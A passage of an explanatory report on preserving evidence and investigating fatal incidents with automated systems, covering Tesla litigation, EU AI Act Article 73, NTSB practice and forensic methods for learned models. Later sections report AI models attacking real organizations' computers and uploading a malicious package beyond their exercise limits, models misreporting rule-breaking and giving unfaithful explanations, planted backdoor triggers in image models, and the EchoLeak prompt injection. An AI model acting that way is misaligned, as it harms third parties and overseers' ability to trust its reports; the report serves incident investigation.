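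But she found a "negligent failure" to locate evidence that Tesla had possessed since the lawsuit began. She ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' fees and costs, including those of their lawyers and experts, for obtaining, evaluating and testing the snapshot and the video.

Electrek's headline therefore claims more than the court found, but the finding leaves some questions open. Thadani and Siddiqui report testimony from a software engineer and manager on the Autopilot team that somebody at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. A Tesla engineer could not explain how the data was deleted or moved, according to a headline summary in Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. Bloom had reviewed the depositions before she ruled, and the plaintiffs had the burden of proving bad faith.

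On 1 August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) reports an award against Tesla of $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Some reports put the verdict at $329 million, which includes the share of compensation assigned to McGee, who had settled separately.

The missing data may have influenced that result. In a motion for a new trial, Tesla (2025) complained that the plaintiffs had spent much of the trial alleging a cover-up. Bloom had ruled that the handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages but let the plaintiffs argue that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the alleged defects. Tesla quoted one of the plaintiffs' experts, who had told the press she thought the jury was punishing a cover-up. Nobody can know how much the issue influenced the jurors, and the plaintiffs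 had other arguments for punishment, including Tesla's decision to let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.

Bloom rejected Tesla's challenge to the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In July, the Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) announced a brief arguing that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to justify punitive damages. The appeal was still listed as pending in August 2026 on *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a case page kept by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

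Copying the Autopilot unit before anyone plugged it in could have prevented most of this in 2019. This may not work for newer cars. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla had been tightening access to crash data, and that he couldn't extract the same data from a car that crashed today.

### When a part goes missing

Evidence can also be lost without anyone switching the machine on, because after a serious crash the insurer often writes the car off and sells the wreck. Mike Nelson, a lawyer who works on such cases, said in a webinar reported by Insurance Journal that one insurer's sale had left parts "strewn all over North America". He advises owners to tell the insurer to put the car on hold. Philip Koopman, an engineer who reviews self-driving software, adds that nobody should touch the car's computer, and that the memory card inside it needs its own chain of custody.

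A component went missing from a Tesla Model Y taxi at the centre of a criminal case in Bergen, Norway. The taxi had left the road on 13 May 2023 and run through a café's outdoor seating. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Model Y taxi crashes in Norway* (2023) reported at the time that nobody was killed or injured. The dispute concerned the pedals and brakes, not automated driving.

After a Tesla crash, the driver said the car had malfunctioned. According to GearCrushers' *A Tesla Crash Just Got More Complicated After Key Data Went Missing*, the car's crash recorder showed the accelerator pressed during both impacts, yet the brake lights were on, and Tesla had no data for the six seconds between the impacts. The police closed the case in December 2024 without establishing whether the driver or the car was at fault.

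An independent analyst later found the dashboard partly dismantled and electrical connections severed. The network card that linked the car to Tesla's servers was gone, according to Mahoning Matters' *A Tesla Crash Just Got More Complicated After Key Data Went Missing*, which credited the Norwegian outlet Motor. Electrek described the card as the part that would have stored or transmitted the missing six seconds of data, which is plausible but impossible to check without the card.

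No one has been able to explain who took the card, or when. It could have been a thief, a mechanic salvaging parts or somebody with a reason to hide the data. A complete custody record would at least have narrowed the suspects to the people who held the car between two dates. The police have since said they will re-examine the case, according to News18a's *Missing Tesla Model Y Telematics Unit in Bergen Crash Prompts Case Review*.

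### Quarantine in hospitals

Hospitals have an established routine for a device that may have harmed a patient. Staff take it out of use, label it, lock it away and keep everything that was attached to it. This is easier because the device is usually small and indoors. But the ward may need the equipment again within the hour, and staff who clean things by habit may remove evidence.

Suppose a patient dies while receiving morphine from an infusion pump, which is much simpler than most autonomous systems. The nurses attend to the patient first. Before anybody presses a button, one of them then photographs the screen and notes the time, the rate setting and any alarm, because silencing an alarm or clearing a setting changes the display. They leave the syringe and tubing attached if that is safe, because the amount of drug left in the syringe shows how much the pump delivered, independently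 of its log.

As with a car, someone has to decide whether to leave the pump's power on. If the pump has stopped pumping but is still on, the hospital's equipment engineers may want to keep it plugged in until they know whether its log survives a flat battery. If it is off, it should stay off. Many pumps connect to the hospital's wireless network to receive new drug limits, so the engineers have to keep the pump off that network. They also have to save the records it has already sent to the hospital's server.

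A quarantined pump goes uncleaned into a sealed bag with a contamination warning, instead of getting the usual wipe-down and return to the equipment store, where the next user might clear the settings. It should not go back to the manufacturer for repair either, since a repair can replace the faulty part and reset the log. If only the manufacturer has the tools to read the log, its engineer can come to the hospital and read it in front of the investigators.

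## Who must preserve the evidence and what may not be changed

Legal duties to preserve evidence depend on the type of machine, the country and who has the machine. A hospital that seals a pump in a bag after a death may be doing more than the law requires. The main European rule written for AI currently covers very few of the machines likely to kill someone.

### Article 73 of the AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. Article 73 requires the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, usually the company that developed it, to report serious incidents to the national authority that polices such products. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report a death as soon as it establishes or suspects that the system caused the death, and no later than 10 days after the provider, or in some cases the organization using the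 system, learns of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first and a full one later.

It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. While investigating, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the competent authorities of the planned change.

The provider therefore has to notify the authority, but it doesn't need permission. Article 73 also sets no waiting period, so the provider could email the authority and start work an hour later.

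Article 73 doesn't require anyone to switch the system off, so unless another law prevents it, the system can keep running and overwriting its logs until the authority acts. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures under the EU's market surveillance regulation. These can include a recall if the product presents a serious risk that can't be removed any other way.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats a change as an alteration if it affects anyone's ability to reconstruct what happened. Examples include updating the software or replacing the hardware of a component involved in the incident, overwriting training data, switching off monitoring tools and modifying log files.

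If Article 73 covered the hypothetical forklift, its maker would have had to notify the authority before installing version 15. But this rule applies only to the provider, in this case the maker, so nobody would have broken it if the warehouse's own engineer had switched the forklift on and lost the log.

It is less clear whether Article 73 restricts changes to the rest of the fleet. It restricts investigations that alter the system, and a corrective update to the other 900 forklifts is not obviously an investigation. The same paragraph also requires corrective action. The draft guidance is broader and would require notice of any change that could harm the assessment. A provider can avoid most of the conflict by saving a verified copy of the old version before sending out the new one.

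### The medical-device rule

Article 89 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, contains almost the same sentence. Until a manufacturer has informed the authorities, it may not alter "the device or a sample of the batch concerned" in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The deadline for reporting a death is also 10 days.

The word "batch" suits physical goods. If engineers cut open one catheter from a batch of 500, they still have 499 to compare. When 900 machines run the same software, investigators need only one saved copy, but one update can replace the software on all 900. The AI Act refers instead to "the AI system concerned", which could mean the one machine in the accident or the software wherever it runs.

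The medical rule gives the authority a larger role. It must monitor the manufacturer's investigation and may intervene or start its own. But Article 89 is about what the manufacturer does. National law and the hospital's own policy determine whether a nurse may wipe down the pump.

### Which machines Article 73 covers

Article 2(2) of the AI Act exempts some high-risk AI systems from most of the Act, including Article 73. The exemption applies to systems that are high-risk because they are part of products covered by the EU laws listed in Section B of Annex I. Those laws cover cars, lorries, motorcycles, tractors, trains, civil aircraft and marine equipment.

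In July 2026 an amending law added machinery to that list. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that keeps a public copy of the Act, published the text as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The change removes most factory robots and the forklift from Article 73. The European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Providers of medical devices report deaths under the Medical Device Regulation and use Article 73 of the EU AI Act only to report breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

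Self-driving cars, metro trains, weapons, medical devices and nearly all factory robots are therefore outside the AI Act's rule on reporting deaths. The rule can still apply to lifts, cable cars and toys in which AI performs a safety function, and to certain listed uses, such as controlling road traffic or deciding which emergency calls get an ambulance first. Software for these uses could contribute to a death indirectly, and the draft guidance counts indirect causes. One of its examples is an AI system that misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to the wrong treatment, but such software is usually a medical device, so a resulting death would normally fall under the medical device rules instead.

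### When it applies

The AI Act's general starting date was 2 August 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* shows that the amending law postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not postpone the chapter that contains Article 73, so *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, a page from the regulation tracking service Digital Policy Alert, lists that article as in force since August 2026.

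In practice the duty may not yet bind anyone. It is already in force, but it depends on the test for deciding which systems are high-risk, which has been postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems put on the market before the postponed dates, unless their design later changes significantly. Read literally, this exemption means the provider of a lift controller sold today would not have to report a death under Article 73 even in 2029, if the design stayed the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

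The duty to keep logs is also in the postponed part of the Act. Article 26 will require organizations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months and to tell the provider immediately about a serious incident.

The 2025 guidance is a draft, and a final version may differ. The law required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025, but it published *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (European Commission, 2025) that September and invited comments until 7 November. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The draft's list of alterations ends with dots in square brackets, where the drafters evidently meant to add more.

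### Rules that protect the scene

Aviation law is much stricter. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the international standard for air accident investigations, requires the country where an aircraft crashes to protect the evidence, keep the aircraft in safe custody until investigators no longer need it, and then release it. The investigator in charge must have unrestricted control over the wreckage.

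In the United States, 49 CFR 830.10 requires the operator to preserve the wreckage, the recorders and the maintenance records until the NTSB takes custody of them or releases them. Until the board takes custody of the wreckage, people may move it only to free someone, protect it from further damage or protect the public. Anyone who has to move it should first sketch or photograph its position, if possible. The operator must also keep its internal memos about the accident until the board allows it to discard them.

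These rules also apply to drones. If a delivery drone falls on and kills someone, its operator can't simply collect it and recharge it. But the preservation duty falls on the operator, so it may not cover data held only on the manufacturer's servers.

Some workplace laws also require permission before anyone moves or changes evidence. In Ontario, after a death or critical injury at work, nobody may disturb, alter or carry away anything connected with the event until an inspector agrees. The law makes exceptions for saving life, preventing unnecessary damage to property, and keeping an essential utility or public transport running. The public transport exception could allow a driverless metro line to reopen while the train involved stays untouched.

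In Britain, a health and safety inspector can order people to leave premises, or anything in them, undisturbed for as long as an investigation reasonably needs. This requirement starts only when the inspector gives the order, and a robot may have restarted by then. American employers must report a work-related death to the federal safety agency within eight hours, but the general federal rules, unlike the separate rules for mines, do not require them to leave the site undisturbed.

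None of these laws was written mainly with software in mind. A ban on altering anything "connected with the occurrence" could arguably cover a remote update, but a manager who ropes off an aisle may not think to disconnect the forklift's radio to prevent one.

### What applies on the road

The United States has no rule for cars equivalent to the aviation rule. Under NHTSA's standing order, companies use a crash-report form to list the kinds of data that exist, including video and crash-recorder data, which helps the agency decide what to demand next. But the order doesn't stop a company from altering the car or updating the fleet in the meantime. It also depends on companies reporting candidly, and the robotaxi company Cruise left important facts out of its reports on a 2023 crash.

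After a road death, a police officer with a warrant may be the first person with legal power to secure the car's computer. The NTSB can take evidence and issue subpoenas, but it investigates very few road crashes. Lawyers for the family can write to the owner and the manufacturer to demand that they keep everything. Such a letter makes it harder for the recipients to claim ignorance later, but the lawyers have to know which data to ask for.

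Britain's Automated Vehicles Act provides for specialist inspectors who will be able to obtain information, enter premises and seize evidence. Obstructing them will be an offence. They will be able to start work without a suspected crime or a lawsuit, but they can't use these powers to preserve evidence until the government brings the provisions into force.

Even with these powers, inspectors may need the manufacturer's engineers to read what they seize.

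### The manufacturer inside the investigation

The NTSB brings manufacturers into its investigations as parties because it has only about 400 staff to cover aircraft, trains, ships, pipelines and roads, and can't employ a specialist in every company's software. The investigator in charge invites organizations whose products, employees or activities were involved and whose technical staff can help. These organizations may include the manufacturer, the operator, a component supplier and the local police.

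The parties' engineers join working groups that examine the wreckage and establish the facts. They see the evidence as it comes in and can propose findings at the end. The board's own staff do the analysis, and its members vote on the probable cause. Parties may not send lawyers or insurers to represent them, and they may not publish information from the investigation without the board's approval.

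#### The dispute over Mountain View

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X using Autopilot drifted out of its lane on Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, and hit a damaged crash cushion at about 71 mph, killing the driver, Walter Huang. Tesla became a party to the NTSB's investigation.

A week after the crash, Tesla announced that the car had not detected Huang's hands on the steering wheel in the last six seconds before impact, and that he had had a clear view of the concrete divider for about five seconds. The NTSB said publicly that it was unhappy with the release of this information. Tesla then issued another statement, blaming Huang for not paying attention.

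On 12 April the NTSB announced that it had revoked Tesla's party status for releasing investigative information before the board had checked it. Tesla said it had already withdrawn because the board's terms would have barred it from releasing information to the public for more than a year.

The NTSB's preliminary report that June confirmed the six-second figure. It also reported, as Tesla had not, that the car had steered left as it approached the divider and had accelerated from 62 to almost 71 mph in the last three seconds without braking. In February 2020 the board concluded that Autopilot had steered the car off course because of the system's limitations, and that Huang had not responded, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone and relied too much on Autopilot. The board also criticized Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers' attention.

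Tesla's early figures were accurate, but they supported only the half of the explanation that favoured Tesla. The NTSB restricts publication to prevent such selective disclosure. Tesla's complaint also had some merit, because a year is a long time for other drivers to wait for information that might affect how they use the same system. The board's preliminary reports partly solve that problem.

#### Whether manufacturers should take part

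The main advantage is expertise, since an engineer who designed a log format can explain in an hour what might take an outsider months to work out. A manufacturer that sees the evidence early can also warn its customers or correct a defect before the final report. And because the parties often have opposing interests, they have a reason to check each other's accounts. For example, a carmaker may want to blame a sensor, while the sensor's supplier may want to blame the software.

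The companies best able to help investigators are often the ones that families will sue. *Safety in the Skies* (1999), a RAND study of the NTSB's aviation work, identified this conflict of interest and recommended that the board rely more on outside laboratories and universities. Families receive briefings but cannot take part in the investigation, while the manufacturer's engineers are present when investigators decide which tests to run.

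An automated vehicle's manufacturer may also have nobody to contradict it. A plane crash investigation usually involves an airline, an engine maker and a pilots' union, each with its own experts. But a carmaker such as Tesla may have written the software, designed the computer and stored the only readable copy of the data.

Removing a party from the investigation is the main sanction, but it also hurts the NTSB. In Mountain View, it excluded the people who best understood Autopilot. The investigation continued because Tesla promised to keep giving technical help and the NTSB could still issue subpoenas. But investigators can only obtain a file by subpoena if someone has kept it and they know to ask for it.

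The board is probably right to keep manufacturers involved. An investigator who has a verified copy of the storage can safely ask the manufacturer to interpret it, because another expert can check the answer later. If the manufacturer has the only copy, the investigator has to trust the manufacturer about both what the data mean and whether they are complete.

### Penalties for lost evidence

Spoliation is the legal term for the loss or destruction of evidence that someone had a duty to keep. A court can respond to it only after the evidence is gone.

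In American federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the civil procedure rules governs lost electronic data. It applies only if all of these are true:

- A party should have preserved the data because a lawsuit was under way or foreseeable.
- It failed to take reasonable steps to do so.
- Nobody can restore or replace the data.

If the lost data harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures to repair that harm, but no more than necessary. Severe penalties require a finding that the party that lost the data intended to deprive the other side of them. The judge may then tell the jury to presume that the data were unfavourable to that party, or decide the whole case against it.

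Proving intent is hard when a machine deletes data automatically. If nobody had found the missing file in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs would still have needed to show that someone intended it to be lost.

Criminal penalties are harsher but also depend on intent. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. Knowingly removing or concealing part of a crashed civil aircraft carries up to 10 years. Neither penalty would apply to a technician who innocently plugs in a computer and starts an update.

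The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make withholding evidence riskier in civil cases over products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If a manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The claimant doesn't have to prove bad intent. But the duty covers only evidence at the manufacturer's disposal, so the parties will probably argue about logs that a machine erased before anyone asked for them.

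For most systems, the AI Act leaves the penalty for breaching Article 73 to each member state and sets no specific EU-wide maximum fine. A provider could therefore be fined much more in one country than in another for losing the same log.

Court penalties also do little about someone outside the lawsuit, such as a salvage yard that crushes a car before anyone tells it to wait. They can't replace the missing facts either. If a court presumed that the forklift's lost log was unfavourable, the worker's family might win its case, but engineers would still not know whether the forklift had failed to detect him, or what to change in the other 900 forklifts.

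## Examining a learned model after the event

Suppose the forklift's maker kept a copy of version 14, and an expert copied the machine's storage before anyone switched it on. Investigators would then have the program that was running when the worker died. The part that detects people is a neural network, which turns a camera image into an answer using millions of numbers called weights. Training set these weights by adjusting them over many examples, and few of them mean anything on their own. Investigators therefore can't search this part for a faulty instruction, as they could in conventional software, where a programmer might have written "greater than" instead of "less than".

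Even the developer may not know which change caused a fault. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its models flatter users excessively. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025), OpenAI suspected several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the problem together.

A learned model may also behave differently each time it runs. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A network that classifies images normally makes no random choices, but a small difference in timing, or in the order in which a chip adds numbers, can change the result in a borderline case. If the model runs on a company's servers, the company can replace it without telling anyone, so an investigator who submits the same input a month later may be testing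 a different model.

### What to save, and in what order

In August 2026, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, proposed a process for investigating AI systems after an incident. They adapted Brezinski and Killalea's rule of collecting first what vanishes soonest, and arrived at this order:

1. Memory on the AI chip, which holds the half-finished calculations. The next request may overwrite it, and investigators can seldom recover it unless somebody built in a way to capture it beforehand.
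2. The context, meaning everything the model received for that decision: its standing instructions, the user's request and any documents the system looked up. It usually disappears with the request unless the operator logs it.
3. Messages in transit between the model and the network or other software.
4. The host computer's ordinary memory.
5. Logs of requests, responses and routing, if somebody had turned logging on.
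6. The store of documents that the system searches. Each edit changes it, so a copy shows only one moment.
7. Records of the system's actions, and any memory it has built up from earlier tasks.
8. The weights.
9. The training data and the records of how the developer made the model.

The list best suits an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by operating other software. A forklift has no document store, but its camera frames and list of tracked objects correspond to the agent's context.

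On a personal computer, investigators can realistically capture ordinary memory. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) describes doing this with standard tools during live chats with language models, because a user's prompts may never be saved to disk.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that investigators can get the shortest-lived evidence the pair list only if somebody arranged to record it in advance, while the longest-lasting evidence, which often explains the most, usually stays with the developer. Vehicles and robots are a partial exception because many carry the model's weights on board, so the police may have the model in their possession but be unable to decrypt it.

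Investigators also need records of what people did. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) includes among these records changes made after release, the organization's documented safeguards and risk assumptions, and the approval route for each decision. These records could show, for example, that a manager had accepted the system's known weakness in poor light.

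Many logs are kept only for a limited time. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Under agreements with some approved customers, it normally kept nothing. A family that finds a lawyer in the sixth week after a death may find that the logs have already been deleted. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period, extending that period if an investigation begins, and setting a longer initial period where an incident would be more likely or more severe.

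### How access limits the conclusions

Dehghantanha and Homayoun organize their process by what investigators can reach, because two people examining the same system may have quite different evidence.

| Access | What investigators can examine | What they can usually conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Full ("white box") | Weights, training data, logs and settings | Which cause inside the model or its training best explains the behaviour |
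| Partial ("grey box") | Logs, instructions, stored documents and action records, but not the weights or training data | How the input led to the harmful action, and a probable cause |
| Outside ("black box") | Inputs, outputs and timing | That the system behaves in a certain way, but seldom why |

They illustrate this with an invented case in which nobody is hurt. A financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorized transaction. The company that supplied the model has full access and traces the behaviour to corrupted examples in its later training. The firm has partial access and finds that a suspicious document in its store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that its policy checks ran as configured.

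Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe a regulator that has only outside access to a model. The regulator builds a substitute that imitates it and shows that the harmful behaviour is systematic, but can't tell whether the cause lay in the model or in its input. The regulator then learns that the supplier has already updated the model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun grade the three conclusions as high, medium and low confidence.

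"High" seems generous, because they themselves warn that the methods for tracing behaviour to training data are often approximate, depend on assumptions and are hard for others to reproduce. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Taylor (2026) found that developers were starting to build simple probes of a model's internal activity into products, but that more advanced methods were not mature enough for broad safety-critical use. The party with full access is also usually the developer, which has a stake in the findings.

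An outside investigator's biggest difficulty is showing that the model under test is the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record linking a behaviour to the version, settings and data that produced it. They note that the EU's AI Act points towards such a record but does not define one. They present their own process as a first scaffold and have not tested it on a set of real investigations.

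### From records to possible causes

Ezell and colleagues offer a way to turn the saved records into hypotheses. They divide the causes of AI agent incidents into three groups:

- System factors are built in before use. They include the training data, the training method, the standing instructions and the code around the model.
- Contextual factors come from the task and the surroundings, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a web page with malicious instructions hidden in it.
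- Cognitive errors are visible failures in carrying out the task. The agent may fail to observe something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice badly. The label describes behaviour and does not assume that the machine thinks like a person.

The scheme was designed for software agents, but it also fits the forklift. A shortage of backlit people in the training images would be a system factor, and the lamp at the end of the aisle a contextual one. Engineers would use the log to identify the cognitive error, which determines which part of the machine they examine. The forklift may have failed to detect the worker, detected him but classified him as shelving, classified him correctly but planned a path too close to him, or planned to stop but braked too late.

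Public information is rarely enough to choose between such possibilities. Ezell and colleagues apply their scheme to EchoLeak, a weakness that security researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but outsiders could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from a user's request, or had told the two apart and complied anyway. To find out, they would have needed the activity logs, the model's written reasoning and the records of Microsoft's changes.

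### Replaying the event

Replay can test a hypothesis about the cause, but Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the result may depend on the model version, the processing of inputs before they reach the model, the random seed (the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices) and much else. A careful replay therefore goes like this:

1. Load the exact version, including the code around the model, and check its hash against the copy from the machine.
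2. Feed in the recorded inputs at their original timing. Raw camera images are better than processed ones, because the fault may lie in the processing.
3. Restore the settings. For a language model these include the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into its choices, and the tools it could use.
4. Run everything on isolated hardware of the same type, with no network connection and no live motors.
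5. Repeat the run many times without changing anything, and count the failures.
6. Change one input, repeat the same number of runs and compare the counts.

People tend to do too few runs in step 5. Suppose version 14 fails to detect the worker in 2% of runs. If the runs are independent, an engineer who does 50 runs has about a 36% chance (0.98^50) of seeing no failures and missing the fault.

If a failure occurs in 2% of runs, it takes 149 runs to get the chance of missing it below 5%, and 228 to get it below 1%. If it occurs once in 1,000 runs, getting the chance below 5% takes almost 3,000. Fifty clean runs rule out only failure rates above about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lower rates can still be dangerous across a fleet. If each of the 900 forklifts met a similar scene once a day, they would fail to detect about 18 people a day at a 2% failure rate.

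Comparisons also need many runs. Suppose the model fails in 2% of runs, and the engineers remove the lamp's glare from the images and get no failures in 50 runs. They would get that result 36% of the time even if the glare had nothing to do with the death. If they instead got 20 failures in 1,000 runs with the glare and none in 1,000 runs without it, the difference would be very hard to explain by chance.

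The arithmetic holds only if the runs are independent. If the software always starts from the same random seed and nothing else varies, 50 runs may be a single run repeated 50 times. The engineers should use the original seed to try to reproduce the event, then vary it to measure how often the failure occurs. Extra runs also don't help if the test rig doesn't recreate the condition that caused the failure. If the forklift's computer was overheating and dropping camera frames, a cool computer in a laboratory may never reproduce the failure.

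Recorded inputs also cover only the path the original forklift took. If the replayed forklift brakes earlier, the remaining images show the aisle from positions it would no longer reach. From that point the engineers need a simulator, whose errors affect the result.

#### Changing one thing at a time

Anthropic used a version of this method in a September 2026 assessment of four incidents, none of them fatal, in which its models broke into real organizations' computers. The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a fictional target and find a secret. Their instructions ruled out internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

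Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. Anthropic's researchers re-ran the model many times from certain points in the record, with either no edits or one piece of evidence changed. With no edits, the model acted against the company's system in about 69% of re-runs. Adding a registration record showing that the business was years old only lowered the rate to 67%. A notice on the system prohibiting access lowered it to 23%, and in nearly all of those re-runs the model read without changing anything. A direct prohibition from the operator lowered the rate to zero. This suggests that the model's behaviour depended much more on signs of permission than on signs that the company was real.

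Re-runs can also show that the original event was unusual. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after it came across the name of a real company. When researchers re-ran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and it never stopped when they replaced the company's name with a fictitious one. Someone who read only the original record might have wrongly concluded that the model stops when it learns its target is real.

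These numbers have weaknesses. Another Claude model simulated the replies from outside systems, and AI graders classified most of the results. The re-runs began partway through the record, so the harmful steps already in it may have made further harmful steps more likely. Anthropic was also investigating its own products, although it has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to the records and its staff for a separate inquiry.

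### Rebuilding a model from memory

Investigators need the exact model to replay the event, and sometimes nobody has kept it. Some systems keep learning after they leave the factory, so the model in the machine may differ from every stored copy.

*AI Psychiatry* (Oygenblik, Yagemann and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that recovers a model from a computer's memory. The tool starts with copies of the main memory and of the memory on the graphics chip, where the weights often are. The graphics memory is a long run of numbers with no markers between the network's layers, so the tool finds the model's outline in main memory, uses it to locate each block of weights, and reassembles the model on the investigator's own computer. In testing, it recovered all 30 models with no change in their accuracy.

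The researchers also simulated a self-driving car that misreads a traffic sign and crashes. They added doctored pictures to the training data of image-recognition models so that a particular mark on a sign would trigger a mistake. The altered models still classified about 95% of images correctly on average, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the sabotage.

A test that used only inputs and outputs took between 41 and 58 hours and missed the sabotage every time. A test on the rebuilt model took about an hour and a half, after up to six hours of recovery, and found it every time, with a few false alarms. This is good evidence that full access matters, at least for planted faults of this kind, but weaker evidence about real crashes, since the researchers designed both the car's fault and the search for it.

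Weights may not be enough to run a model again, because developers often add custom code. *Achieving Zen* (Oygenblik, Dermendzhiev and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to recover that code. Its tool compares the unknown model with a library of public ones, identifies the one it was probably based on, and works out what the developer changed. In a drone example, the tool picked out the model's 342 functions from the 59,054 in memory. It identified the base model as YOLOv5, a public object-detection model, and produced a patch that let the researchers run the drone's version. It identified the correct base model for all 21 models tested.

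Both tools need a complete image of a running machine's memory. Hardware that encrypts or isolates its memory can prevent investigators from getting one. *Achieving Zen* also assumes software written in Python, whereas the software that controls vehicles is often written in compiled languages such as C++. If every machine in a fleet runs identical weights, a stored copy of the right version is easier to get and just as good. But memory recovery may become more important, since Taylor expects some future systems may keep changing their weights while in use.

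### The system's own account

Some machines can now produce an explanation of what they did. A robot that plans with a language model may log its written reasoning before it acts, and an investigator can ask it afterwards why it acted. The ethical black box described earlier also has a field for the reason behind each decision. If a programmer wrote a rule that stops the robot when a sensor reading is too high, the same code can record that reason accurately, but the reasons a learned model gives are much less dependable.

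When a language model explains an earlier answer, it does a new calculation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that this calculation starts with the answer already given and may never use the information that produced it. The explanation could be a plausible story based on the answer alone.

*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) tested three older language models on the demonstrably wrong actions of a separate program. Two of the models each produced a fluent justification in 16 of 20 cases, and the third did so in 19. Twenty cases are too few to rank the models, but the results give investigators good reason to worry about having a chatbot interpret a shut-down machine's logs.

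A model's admission of fault may be no more informative than an excuse. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), researchers gave six leading models the narrow task of judging a writer's age, then told them the correct answer and asked for an explanation. The models blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. Their explanations were often self-critical, but the researchers concluded that they were better read as plausible text than as a record of how the models had reached their judgments.

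Models' accounts of what they did also omit conduct that matters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model it checked sometimes broke the rules of its security tests. When the testers asked about this, the models' answers did not consistently acknowledge the rule-breaking and described it as wrong less than half the time.

Reasoning that a model writes before acting is usually better evidence than an explanation it gives afterward, because it can affect what the model does next, but it is still incomplete. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave 12 models questions with a hint at the answer and measured how often they acknowledged the hint's influence in their written reasoning. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. The scoring was also uncertain, since one method gave an overall rate of 69.7% and another gave 82.6%.

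In a rougher keyword count, references to the hint appeared in 93% of one model's working notes and in none of its final answers. An operator that saves only the final answers could therefore lose most of the useful evidence.

Tests of this kind may be too harsh. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, though its experiments used fairly small models. *What Would Falsify It?* adds that an explanation that omits the real cause may have either ignored it or used it without naming it. More transcripts can't show which happened, so investigators have to look inside the model. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* judged that existing methods, including reading a model's reasoning, largely work on today's systems but depend on features that later systems may lack.

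#### A stated belief that didn't explain the conduct

Anthropic revised its own findings for this reason. In the most serious of its incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) largely accepted this explanation and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have relied on the model's written statements to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

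The later work compared the model's statements with its actions. When researchers showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of Mythos 5, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The original model had clearly made that judgment in only about 1% of its actions. The researchers then replayed the moment when it settled on the upload plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of re-runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of re-runs, about as often as before.

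One unambiguous line stating that the host was live on the public internet stopped the model from using its original route. Its stated belief was therefore relevant, but poorly explained why it had carried on despite so many weaker signs.

Its answers were unstable too. It normally acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the question said the answer was a private note that the operators would not read. In 75% of answers, Opus 4.7 said it had permission to attack its target, but when asked who had granted that permission, it admitted every time that it had none. An investigator who asks only one question, in one form, may get an answer that depends mostly on the wording.

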